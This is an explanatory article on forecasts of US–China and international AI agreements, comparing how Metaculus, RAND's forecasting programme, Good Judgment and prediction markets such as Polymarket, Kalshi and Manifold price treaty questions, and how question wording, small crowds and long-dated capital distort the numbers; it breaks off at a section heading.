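# Forecasting International and US–China AI Agreements: Crowds, Markets, Expert Surveys and Their Record

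## What is being forecast, and who forecasts it

Forecasts of international AI agreements are probabilities that governments will conclude some deal about artificial intelligence by a set date. Since about 2021 people have made such forecasts on public websites, in prediction markets and in expert surveys, and many of the questions concern the United States and China. One example is *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) on Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users enter. The treaty had to control or monitor AI development, and forecasters gave a separate probability for each of several deadlines. In October 2024 the combined forecast was 1% for a treaty before 2025, 20% before 2030 and 37% before 2040. Metaculus closed the 2025 part of the question as No on 1 January 2025 because there had been no treaty.

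Forecasting 1% with less than three months to go takes little skill, so this success is weak evidence that the crowd forecasts well. During those months, on 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an agreement about AI between the two countries, but it did not affect the Metaculus question because it was not a treaty and did not cover AI development. Anyone who had taken the 1% to mean that the two governments would agree on nothing about AI that year would have been wrong within weeks.

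### From talks to a verified treaty

The possible agreements differ in how much they require of governments. The least demanding is an official dialogue, in which government delegations meet without taking on any obligations. The United States and China held one on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Even a question about talks can set a high bar. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022, before the programme took its present name) was about an "ongoing" dialogue centred on emerging technologies and modelled on the Obama-era Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Eighty people made 282 forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 1.01%. The Geneva meeting took place almost two years after the question closed, and it might not have counted anyway because no second round followed.

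Meetings between scholars do not count as official dialogue either, though they can matter. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, completing 11 rounds by January 2025. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, said that the participants had found common ground on human control of nuclear launches before the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the idea. It is harder to know whether the talks caused the endorsement.

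A political commitment is a joint statement or promise between governments with no legal force. Examples include the Lima statement and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023. Forty-five other countries, not including China, had endorsed the declaration by that November, Breaking Defense reported in *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Governments can find even unenforceable wording hard to accept. The United States removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the declaration to avoid deterring other states from endorsing the rest.

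A signed treaty is a text its signatories intend to become law, but signing is usually not the last step. States ratify through their own procedures, and the treaty takes effect once enough of them have done so. The main AI example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in September 2024. Diplomats have not produced a text to sign on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva works by consensus, which gives every state a veto, and by late 2023 it had been deadlocked for a decade. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), 48 forecasters put the chance of an American signature before 2031 at 5%.

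A treaty in force binds the states that have joined it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the standard example, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties.

The most demanding agreement is a limit on AI development that other countries can verify, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model, checked by inspections. No such limit exists, though campaigners have drafted a treaty that no government has signed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Under its first article, each party would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence by any means, and to prevent such work at home. In the preamble, the parties also undertake to help verify AI activities around the world.

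A treaty must be signed before it can enter into force, and a treaty in force may or may not contain a verified limit, so forecasts should give each of these outcomes a probability no higher than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a US–China AI treaty a 20% chance of being signed by some date, expects half of such treaties to enter into force in time, and expects a quarter of those to contain a limit that outsiders can check. The chance of a verified limit in a treaty in force is then 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 2.5%. Using the 20% figure for that chance would overstate it by a factor of eight.

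The lower steps need not happen in order. Governments can issue a joint statement without a working dialogue, which is more or less what happened in Lima, and a dialogue may not lead to any further step. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that US–China talks should be a regular exchange of technical practice, without concessions or the goal of a binding treaty. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to produce agreements that put some constraints on AI in both countries. News of a dialogue should raise a forecaster's estimate for a treaty considerably more if both governments hold McGuire's view than if they want only technical exchange.

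### The US–China record up to the end of 2025

- *15 November 2023, Woodside, California.* After meeting Xi, Biden announced that experts from the two countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI. A few days earlier the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Biden announced no ban. Breaking Defense saw no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction, and noted that US law arguably stops a president from making one without Congress.
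- *May 2024, Geneva.* The Americans sent technical specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US side wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI and the Chinese side wanted an end to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The meeting made no meaningful progress.
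- *16 November 2024, Lima.* Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any sort before the meeting. The United States had already written a similar rule into its own policy a month earlier. MacCarthy and Schonander think that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each wanted the policy for its own reasons.
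- *January 2025, Washington.* Donald Trump began a second term. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the new administration as hostile to multilateral AI governance, though it also finds that cooperation between researchers survived. In September Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a retired American general, wrote that it remained to be seen whether governments would follow through on Lima. Official talks on AI did not restart that year; the two presidents agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026.

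None of this legally bound either country. Biden made an announcement to the press at Woodside, Geneva was a meeting, and Shanahan calls the Lima statement a "nonbinding consensus". A forecaster looking back from the end of 2025 could therefore draw on one round of official talks and one political commitment, but no treaty.

### How forecasters use such a record

Forecasters can use a record like this one to set a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If, say, 4 of 40 earlier summits between rival powers had produced an arms agreement, the base rate for that reference class would be 10%. "I begin with a historical base rate and then adjust for the current context," one forecaster explains in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. AI agreements have no obvious reference class. All summits, all arms-control negotiations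 and all US–China dialogues are defensible choices, and they give different base rates.

Forecasters also need to know a question's resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends as Yes or No. To resolve a question is to close it and record the result. The criteria can be very specific. The market shown in Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* (2026), a page of live trading data, would resolve Yes only if Trump or the administration made a definitive announcement by 22 May 2026. Announcing a dialogue on AI risk or governance was enough, even if the dialogue had yet to begin, but negotiations and expressions of openness did not count.

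### Platforms that ask for probabilities

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, where anyone can register and forecast. The headline number, as Metaculus' *FAQ* explains, is the median of everyone's latest probabilities, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters mostly compete for a public track record and medals, and some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate. Nonprofits and research institutes also bring their own topics to the site. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, produced the report *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) with Metaculus.

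Metaculus staff decide how each question resolves. Besides Yes and No, they can mark a question Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Before 2023, a single category covered both cases. It was applied to a question about whether Russia would order a general mobilisation, because Russia ordered a partial one and the criteria had not properly allowed for that. The same could happen with AI diplomacy if a government announces a "protocol" or "channel" that the question's writers did not anticipate.

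The RAND Forecasting Initiative worked in a similar way but had closer ties to government. It began in early 2020 as Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) reports that Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. It also describes a difficulty that affects the whole subject. Policymakers want answers to large questions, such as whether US–China tensions are rising, but only small questions have answers that everyone can check. Foretell therefore asked several small questions that bear on the large one, adapting an idea from the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

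For US–China tensions, the project chose four measures: trade, skilled-worker visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The staff projected each one from past data and asked the crowd to predict it too. The crowd expected $505 billion of trade in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval ($156 billion) gives 0.9, which can be compared with the results for the other measures. The average of the four was 0.6 in the direction of more tension. This score measures how far the crowd's forecasts were from the projections, not the probability that relations will break down. Using these four indicators to represent "tensions" is also a judgement by whoever picked them.

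On 31 January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). The University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS ran it with the company Cultivate Labs, on a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. By then more than 2,000 people had taken part. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told them that US government policymakers would now define the questions. The question about a US–China dialogue opened the same day. In February 2024 the programme moved to RAND, an American policy research organisation (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). That year its forecasters came from 66 countries and answered 124 questions, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*. The programme has since ended, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 3,433 forecasters and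 409 questions, 298 of them scored.

Participants applied to join, needed no particular background, and gave a written reason with each probability. Some earned occasional rewards, and those with strong records could become "Pros" with a monthly stipend. The team running the site made the final decision on the correct answer. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the crowd forecast was at first the unweighted mean of all individual forecasts, with a plan to give the best forecasters more weight later.

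Whether a forecasting site reports the mean or the median of its users' forecasts matters for unlikely events. If five people put the chance of a treaty at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.4%, because the one high forecast raises the mean but has little effect on the median. Two sites whose users hold identical opinions can therefore publish quite different probabilities.

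Good Judgment is a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with Barbara Mellers, called its most accurate members "superforecasters". AI Impacts' summary of the results, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead, but cautions that this may not hold for other kinds of question. That caution applies to forecasts of treaties with deadlines in the 2030s, which look much further ahead than any the tournament tested.

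Good Judgment now runs a public site, Good Judgment Open, which has more than 100,000 users, and a separate private platform for professional Superforecasters. According to the company's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, they discuss clients' questions there, and a proprietary algorithm combines their answers every day. The company does not publish the algorithm, but *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes the method that won the tournament. It gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, then "extremized" the result by pushing it towards 0 or 100%. This makes sense because if several people have different evidence and each independently arrives at 10%, all the evidence together probably justifies something lower. The case for the adjustment is much weaker when everybody relies on the same news reports.

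### Markets

On these platforms forecasters type in a probability. In a prediction market they trade, and the price serves as the probability. A guide by the law firm Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York on a certain day. Someone who buys "yes" at $0.75 gains 25 cents if that much snow falls and otherwise loses the 75 cents, so buying makes sense only if they think the chance is above 75%. Enough trading should bring the price close to what informed traders believe. According to ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to "augment collective intelligence"*, most organisations that use crowd forecasting ask for probabilities directly, and markets are the norm where real money is involved.

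Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and its users trade with one another at prices they set themselves. If one person offers $0.60 for "yes" and another offers $0.40 for "no", the trade goes through because the offers add up to $1. The displayed probability is normally the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are $0.34 and $0.40, Polymarket displays 37%, even though nobody may have traded at that price. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last trade price instead.

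Anyone can propose an outcome for a Polymarket question by putting up a bond, typically $750, and anyone else has two hours to dispute it with a bond of the same size. After a second dispute, holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, vote on the outcome, as Polymarket's *Resolution* explains. This process hardly matters for an election, but token holders could end up deciding whether a vague communiqué about AI "guardrails" counts as an agreement between two governments.

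Kalshi is an American exchange that files its rules with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Customers can hold a contract to the end or sell it early, and Kalshi determines the winning side under rules set beforehand. If missing data or another contingency makes the outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi decides on a fair split of the payout between the two sides. Built In's *What Is Kalshi* lists eight states where legal challenges may keep people from using the exchange.

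Manifold uses play money called mana. According to its *FAQ*, traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progress, and can turn their winnings into charitable donations but not cash. The person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. This makes it easy to ask about things that no official source will ever confirm, but it also means the answer rests on one person's judgement.

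A small play-money market may have nobody on the other side of a bet, so Manifold supplies an automated trader. According to the site's *Guide to Market Types*, this trader holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two quantities constant. With equal weights, their product stays the same. If the pool holds 100 of each, the probability is 50%. When someone spends 10 mana on "yes", the pool grows to 110 of each, and the buyer then takes out "yes" shares until the product is back at 10,000, which leaves about 91. The probability is now 110 / (110 + 91), or roughly 55%. In a pool with 1,000 shares on each side, the same bet would have moved the probability by about half a percentage point.

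### Invited panels

Researchers also put questions about AI agreements to people they select, such as AI scientists, arms-control specialists or superforecasters. They typically ask once or in a few rounds and report the median answer. Panel members may get a fee, and sometimes a prize for accuracy, but many take part because they work on the subject.

Choosing the participants avoids one weakness of open websites, where few of the people forecasting a US–China treaty may know much about either government. But the result then depends on whom the researchers consider an expert. A specialist in machine learning has no special knowledge of how the US Senate ratifies a treaty. A panel's forecasts about 2040 also can't be checked for many years.

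## How wording, crowd size and market prices shape a US–China forecast

In December 2024, Metaculus had very different forecasts for two questions about almost the same US–China treaty. Both concern "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". The question described above is whether the two countries will be "party to" such a treaty, and its forecasts were 20% before 2030, 30% before 2035 and 37% before 2040, unchanged from October. The other, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is whether a treaty will be "signed by" both countries, and its forecasts for the same dates were 35%, 58% and 70%. A journalist could have cited Metaculus to support a claim that a treaty by 2040 was likely or a claim that it was unlikely.

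### What the legal difference explains

A country that is party to a treaty is bound by it, which normally requires ratification as well as a signature. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and a quarter of a century later neither had ratified it. The "signed by" wording should therefore have the higher probability, and it does at every deadline.

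American presidents make many binding deals as executive agreements, which need no Senate vote and can take effect on signature. If Metaculus staff counted one of these as a "treaty", both questions would probably resolve Yes on the same day.

A smaller difference is that one title has "before the following years" and the other has "in the following years". Metaculus staff evidently read "in 2025" as "by the start of 2025", since they closed that part of the question on 1 January. But a country can stop being a party to a treaty. A treaty that both countries joined in 2027 and left in 2029 would satisfy the "signed by" question for 2030 but might not satisfy the other.

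These differences explain why one number is lower, but it is much harder to work out the size of the gap from them. If slow ratification caused the gap, the "party to" forecast should start low and catch up later, because treaties signed in 2028 or 2029 would enter into force in the early 2030s. One can check this by converting the December 2024 forecasts into hazard rates, the chance per year that the event happens if it has not happened yet. For a five-year period, the hazard rate is 1 − (the chance of no treaty by the end ÷ the chance of no treaty by the start)^(1/5). For signature, this gives about 8.3% a year up to 2030, 8.4% a year from 2030 to 2035 and 6.5% a year after that. For being a party, it gives about 4.4%, 2.6% and 2.1% over the same periods.

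Slow ratification would produce the opposite pattern. The "party to" rate is highest in the first five years, when there has been the least time for ratification, and it falls by about 40% when a backlog of signed treaties should be coming into force.

One person could still hold both sets of views, but they would have to think that roughly half of signed treaties never bind both countries (20 out of 35 is 57%, 30 out of 58 is 52%, and 37 out of 70 is 53%). That isn't absurd, given the fate of the test-ban treaty. But it also means that hardly any treaties are merely delayed, which seems unlikely with the US Senate.

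### What a small crowd explains

A simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions. Metaculus does not require forecasts on one question to agree with forecasts on another, and few people answered either question. In January 2025, the "signed by" question had 19 forecasters and stood at 35%, 59% and 71%.

By August 2025 it had 26 forecasters, and its forecast had dropped to a 26% chance before 2030, 40% before 2035 and 50% before 2040. These figures come from *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that groups questions on the future of AI. The "party to" question had 22 forecasters, who gave a 16% chance before 2030 and 25% before 2035. Other questions on the page drew far more people, including 627 for the one on when AIs will write programs that can themselves write AIs.

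The gap between the "signed by" and "party to" forecasts had therefore shrunk from 15 points to 10 for 2030, and from 28 points to 15 for 2035, although the law of treaties did not change in those eight months. Some of the narrowing would be expected if everybody became more pessimistic, since scaling two numbers down also scales down the difference. But the "party to" forecast for 2035 fell by only a sixth. If the "signed by" forecast had fallen by the same proportion, it would have gone from 58% to about 48%, but it went to 40%.

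A median can fall even if nobody changes their mind. When 19 forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the tenth. If seven newcomers join, all more sceptical than the rest, the median of the 26 lies halfway between the 13th and 14th forecasts, which are the sixth and seventh of the original 19. About two-thirds of the original group thought that figure too low. This is the extreme case, and some of the original 19 may well have updated. Recent forecasts also get extra weight, so one or two active users can matter more than this calculation allows.

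If 19 forecasters are a random draw from a larger pool of similar forecasters, the pool's median has about a 94% chance of lying between the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest forecasts in the sample. When those two forecasts are, say, 15% and 60%, a headline median of 35% is compatible with the larger pool considering a treaty anywhere from unlikely to somewhat more likely than not. The people who choose to answer a question about AI treaties are not a random draw, so the real uncertainty is larger.

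Most plausibly, the legal difference accounts for a gap of perhaps 5 to 10 points for 2030, and much of the 28-point gap for 2035 came from which forecasters happened to take part. By the August 2025 figures, a treaty signed before 2030 has about a 60% chance of also binding both countries by then. That is still rather optimistic about ratification, unless the forecasters had executive agreements in mind.

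The "party to" forecasts on Metaculus in October 2025 were the same, and each came from 22 people, possibly the same ones. Both are now old and predate all three 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi.

### Narrower terms

A third Metaculus question has much tighter wording. It concerns a "formal, verifiable bilateral treaty or accord specifically limiting" the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, by 31 December 2030. In October 2025 the forecast was 5%, apparently from 54 people. The question is listed as related to Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021), which is about American nuclear doctrine.

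This question requires only a signature, so the natural comparison is with the 26% for a signed treaty before 2030. The narrower question has an extra year and still gets a fifth of the probability. Its adjectives do a lot of work:

- "Bilateral" rules out a United Nations treaty that both countries join.
- "Specifically limiting" rules out a treaty that only monitors AI development, which the broad question would accept.
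- "Verifiable" rules out promises that nobody can check.
- "Accord" goes the other way, since it lets in documents less solemn than a treaty.

Two crowds can give forecasts that differ by a ratio of five to one without disagreeing, if one question is narrower than the other. If the narrower question added three independent conditions, each met by 58% of the treaties that satisfy the broad question, the chance would fall from 26% to 5%. A newer Metaculus question, on an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029, stood at 9% in June 2026.

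Manifold's question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* has the most elaborate terms. "Track 1" means official talks between governments. The question resolves Yes only if the two governments issue a joint document by the end of 2027 that commits them to a shared way of testing AI models for danger, defined as "a specific, named set" of tests, evaluation protocols or standards. A promise to work towards safety does not count, and a promise to develop a benchmark together counts only if the document already gives its technical parameters, capability thresholds or named method. If each country keeps its own standard and recognises the other's, the question resolves No, unless both adopt identical protocols.

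For an agreement to count, cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies must also endorse the document, and official government sites must publish it in coordination. Two separate statements are enough if they are nearly identical, refer to the same agreement and come out within 24 hours of each other. A multilateral text counts only if it singles out a commitment between the United States and China.

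The diplomacy of late 2026 is a good test of all these wordings. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November the governments were working on a channel for serious incidents and planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That exchange is close to the subject of the Manifold question but would not meet its criteria, because each side would keep its own tests. The dialogue and the alert channel are not treaties, so they do not resolve the two broad Metaculus questions, and neither limits AGI. All four questions could therefore remain unresolved despite this diplomacy.

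A market's resolution criteria sometimes don't match its title. Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* sounds like a question about diplomacy, but it resolves Yes if the United States lifts its export controls on current high-performance AI chips, which it could do without any agreement with China. It also resolves Yes if major American and Chinese entities, including private companies, announce a joint frontier language model. The 16% price in one copy of the market is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of an agreement between governments.

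A purpose clause can also matter. One option in Manifold's *AI singularity props* requires at least the United States and China to sign an agreement before 2027 that restricts frontier AI research "to mitigate extinction risks". If the two presidents restricted research because they feared cyberattacks or unemployment, the AI system that manages the options, clarifies their criteria and resolves them would have to decide whether that qualifies.

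Vague wording also raises the risk of annulment, which the headline probability does not include. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical share of Metaculus questions that end in annulment at about 8%. They estimate that about 4% of the questions from their own system, which uses AI agents to write questions and reject ambiguous ones, need annulling. The Manifold benchmark question also came from an automated pipeline, which probably explains why it reads like a contract. Detailed terms make a question easier to judge but also make the event less likely, and a reader who sees only the question's title will not know by how much.

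The figures for the treaty and accord questions, with the dates on which they stood, are as follows.

| Source | What must happen | Deadline | Date read | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Both countries are "party to" a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | Before 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | October and December 2024 | – | 20% / 30% / 37% |
| Metaculus | Same | Same | July 2025 | – | 19% / 30% / 40% |
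| Metaculus | Same | Before 2030 / 2035 | August 2025 | 22 | 16% / 25% |
| Metaculus | Such a treaty is "signed by" both countries | Before 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | December 2024 | – | 35% / 58% / 70% |
| Metaculus | Same | Same | January 2025 | 19 | 35% / 59% / 71% |
| Metaculus | Same | Same | August 2025 | 26 | 26% / 40% / 50% |
| Metaculus | Both sign a "formal, verifiable" bilateral accord limiting AGI | 31 December 2030 | October 2025 | 54 | 5% |
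| Manifold | Joint document commits both to a named, shared safety benchmark | 31 December 2027 | April 2026 | 0 traders | 25% |
| Manifold | Both sign an agreement restricting frontier research because of extinction risk | Before 2027 | 7 March 2026 | – | 9% |

### Prices that nobody has tested

The 25% for the shared benchmark is the market's opening price. No one had traded, so it is not a forecast. The pipeline that wrote the question gave its own estimate of 7% in the accompanying text. Anyone who collects market probabilities automatically would record 25% instead.

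Traders had little incentive to correct such an obvious error. Manifold's automated trader held a pool of 100 mana. Suppose this was 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, weighted so that the opening probability was 25%. By the formula described above, a trader who wants to push the price down to 7% has to spend about 205 mana on No, and gets about 236 No shares. If the answer is No, the trader makes 31 mana, but has to wait until the end of 2027. If 7% is the right probability, the average gain is under 15 mana. New users start with 1,000 mana, so the correction would tie up a fifth of their money for most of two years and earn them about 7% on average.

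Markets with few traders have a milder form of the same problem. The option on restricting research because of extinction risk was at 9% on 7 March 2026 and 6% on Manifold three days later. News or a single person's bet may have caused the drop. The "AI partners" market had 18 traders and a total volume of 446 mana. Real-money markets can also have few traders. The May 2026 contract on a US–China AI safety channel had seven traders and $72 of volume when Struct recorded it.

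The economist Charles Manski showed that when traders disagree, the price does not determine their average belief, even in a busy market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites this result. In Manski's simplest case, traders have equal budgets and each bets everything on the side that looks underpriced. When Yes costs 20 cents, a dollar buys five Yes shares or 1.25 No shares. The numbers of Yes and No shares have to match, so a fifth of the traders must be buying Yes. We can infer only that a fifth of them put the chance above 20% and the rest put it below. If the Yes buyers put it just above 20% and everyone else puts it at 0%, the average belief is about 4%. If the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else puts the chance just below 20%, the average is about 36%.

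This matters for AI treaties because opinions about them vary widely. Some people expect a warning shot that leads Washington and Beijing to negotiate, and others think the Senate would never ratify anything. Either group could be large, within limits, at a price of 20 cents.

### Money locked up for years

Long deadlines distort prices for a different reason. Take a contract that pays $1 if the two countries sign a treaty within four years, and suppose that everybody knows the chance is 5%. A No share is then worth 95 cents on average when the market settles. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will not pay 95 cents for it today, because the same money in a bank would grow by about 17% in the meantime. The most the trader will pay is

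0.95 ÷ 1.04⁴ = 0.95 ÷ 1.170 ≈ 0.81.

On an exchange where a Yes share and a No share together cost $1, a No price of 81 cents means a Yes price of 19 cents. So the Yes price can stay near 19 cents while every informed trader thinks the chance is 5%. Even if the treaty were impossible, Yes could trade at about 14 or 15 cents.

The price can stay at 19 cents, but it doesn't have to. A trader who follows the same reasoning would pay only 0.05 ÷ 1.170, or about 4 cents, for a Yes share. Between 4 and 19 cents, a careful trader wouldn't gain enough from buying either Yes or No to make up for the wait, so whatever price an enthusiast or the market's creator leaves in that range can persist. Someone must have bought Yes at 19 cents, perhaps a person who believes in the treaty or hopes to sell to a more excited buyer after a summit.

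The upper end of the range rises as the deadline gets further away. With the same 5% chance and 4% interest, Yes can stay as high as 9 cents one year before settlement, 12 cents at two years, and 36 cents at ten. A market on a treaty before 2037 could therefore show a price seven times the true chance, and traders buying No would still not expect to earn more than the interest rate.

The distortion also creates false trends. If Yes starts at 19 cents and nobody's opinion changes, the price can fall to 16 cents after a year, 12 after two and 9 after three because the wait for the payout is getting shorter. Somebody watching the chart would conclude that hopes for a treaty were fading. This decline comes only from interest, unlike the similar decline in real forecasts, which fall as a fixed deadline approaches because less time remains to reach a treaty.

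Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying traders while they wait. Polymarket pays a "Holding Reward" of 4% a year on positions in certain markets. It samples the value of each user's positions hourly, pays the reward daily from its own treasury, and reserves the right to change the rate or limit the total. If a trader could also earn 4% elsewhere, waiting costs nothing, so the trader will pay up to 95 cents for a No share and Yes falls to 5 cents, the true chance. If the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, the reward covers most but not all of the cost of waiting, so the trader will pay about 91 cents and Yes can stay near 9.

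Polymarket pays this yield on only a few markets. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* lists the 2028 US presidential election, the 2026 midterms, and contracts on who will lead Russia, China, Turkey, Israel and Ukraine. None of these is about an AI agreement. The Polymarket Guide still gave the rate as 4% in May 2026. The full 19-cent calculation applies to any contract on a US–China treaty that is outside the scheme.

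Manifold's mana earns no bank interest, but a trader who puts it into a market closing in 2027 cannot use it for quicker bets, so the same error arises with a different interest rate. Metaculus forecasters don't stake anything, so their long-dated forecasts avoid this error. They also have less incentive to correct a stale forecast, because someone who disagrees with an outdated 35% gains some points but no money.

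### The record of thin and distant markets

These are reasons to expect errors, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of their size, though mostly from elections and sport.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) examines the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the highest volume. For 679 of them, the study could compare the price a week before settlement with the outcome. It counts a price as accurate if it was within 25 points of the result, so a market at 80 cents passes if the answer is Yes. Prices missed by more than 25 points in 19 markets (11%) in the quarter with the most attention, compared with 145 of the other 508 (29%).

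Markets with less attention were badly wrong two to three times as often as the busiest ones. Trading in them was also more concentrated, which the study measures by adding up the squares of each wallet's share. The resulting index corresponds to about 70 to 77 equally large traders in the busiest markets and 10 to 23 in the others.

Applying this to AI agreements has two problems. First, a price of 30 cents in a market that resolves Yes counts as a failure, yet events with a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. Some of the difference may therefore reflect harder questions and not worse traders. Second, "low attention" is relative. The 145 failures had an average volume of more than $5 million each, about 75,000 times the $72 traded on the May contract on an AI safety channel. We can't learn from the study how a market that small performs, but it presumably does worse.

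More trading does not reliably make a market more accurate, however. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. PredictIt, a small exchange that historically capped positions at $850, did better than chance in 93% of its markets. The figure was 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, which had by far the most trading. The three exchanges did not list identical questions, which may explain some of the gap.

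The largest study covers time as well as trading. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The method is to fit a line between prices and outcomes on the scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If prices are accurate, a is 0 and b is 1. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so events priced at 80 cents happen more than 80% of the time and events priced at 20 cents happen less than 20% of the time. Averaged across all market types, b is 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. In Kalshi's political markets, b is 1.83 between a week and a month before closing and 1.73 more than a month before. In Polymarket's political markets, b averages 1.45.

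Locked-up money would push prices in this direction, but lost interest can't be the main cause. In the final week before a political market closes, interest at 4% a year amounts to less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar, yet b is already 1.83 for trades two to seven days ahead. Le does not claim to know what else keeps political prices near the middle. Possible explanations in the older literature include traders who enjoy long shots and traders who misjudge small probabilities. On Kalshi, larger political trades were made at prices further from the truth, with b at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. The estimate of the same gap on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on.

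Results from other fields suggest that one correction won't suit every market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that in sports markets, the price of a single bet behaves like a probability in the middle of a contract's life but not in the final minutes. According to Le, Kalshi's weather prices are too extreme in the last two days and slightly too moderate before that. Older work cited in the study of Polymarket's weather markets found that election markets beat polls over long horizons. But a market can beat its rivals on average and still forecast unlikely events poorly, and almost every question about an AI treaty concerns an unlikely event.

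In the worked example, Le's correction, with b = 1.73 and a set to 0, turns a price of 19 cents for the treaty contract into a probability of about 7.5%, and a price of 9 cents into just under 2%. That brings the first price most of the way back to the 5% it started from. The correction is rough because Le estimates that about half of the variation in b between kinds of market is noise, and the category "beyond a month" includes both contracts with five weeks left and contracts with several years left. Le's political markets are also mostly about elections and government policy. For a price of 19 cents on a treaty four years away, a reader is probably safer assuming a single-digit probability than 19%, and safer still if they also check how many people have traded.

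## Forecasts of compute limits, moratoriums and multilateral treaties

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day. The question had 144 forecasters, compared with 22 and 26 for the two treaty questions above, so a couple of active users can't shift the forecast far. It is probably the best single estimate of how likely the two governments are to restrain AI itself.

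On the same list, 111 forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would control an American AI company or project before 2029. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the US government is more than twice as likely to take control of an AI project as to agree with China on limiting such projects.

### How strict a limit would have to be

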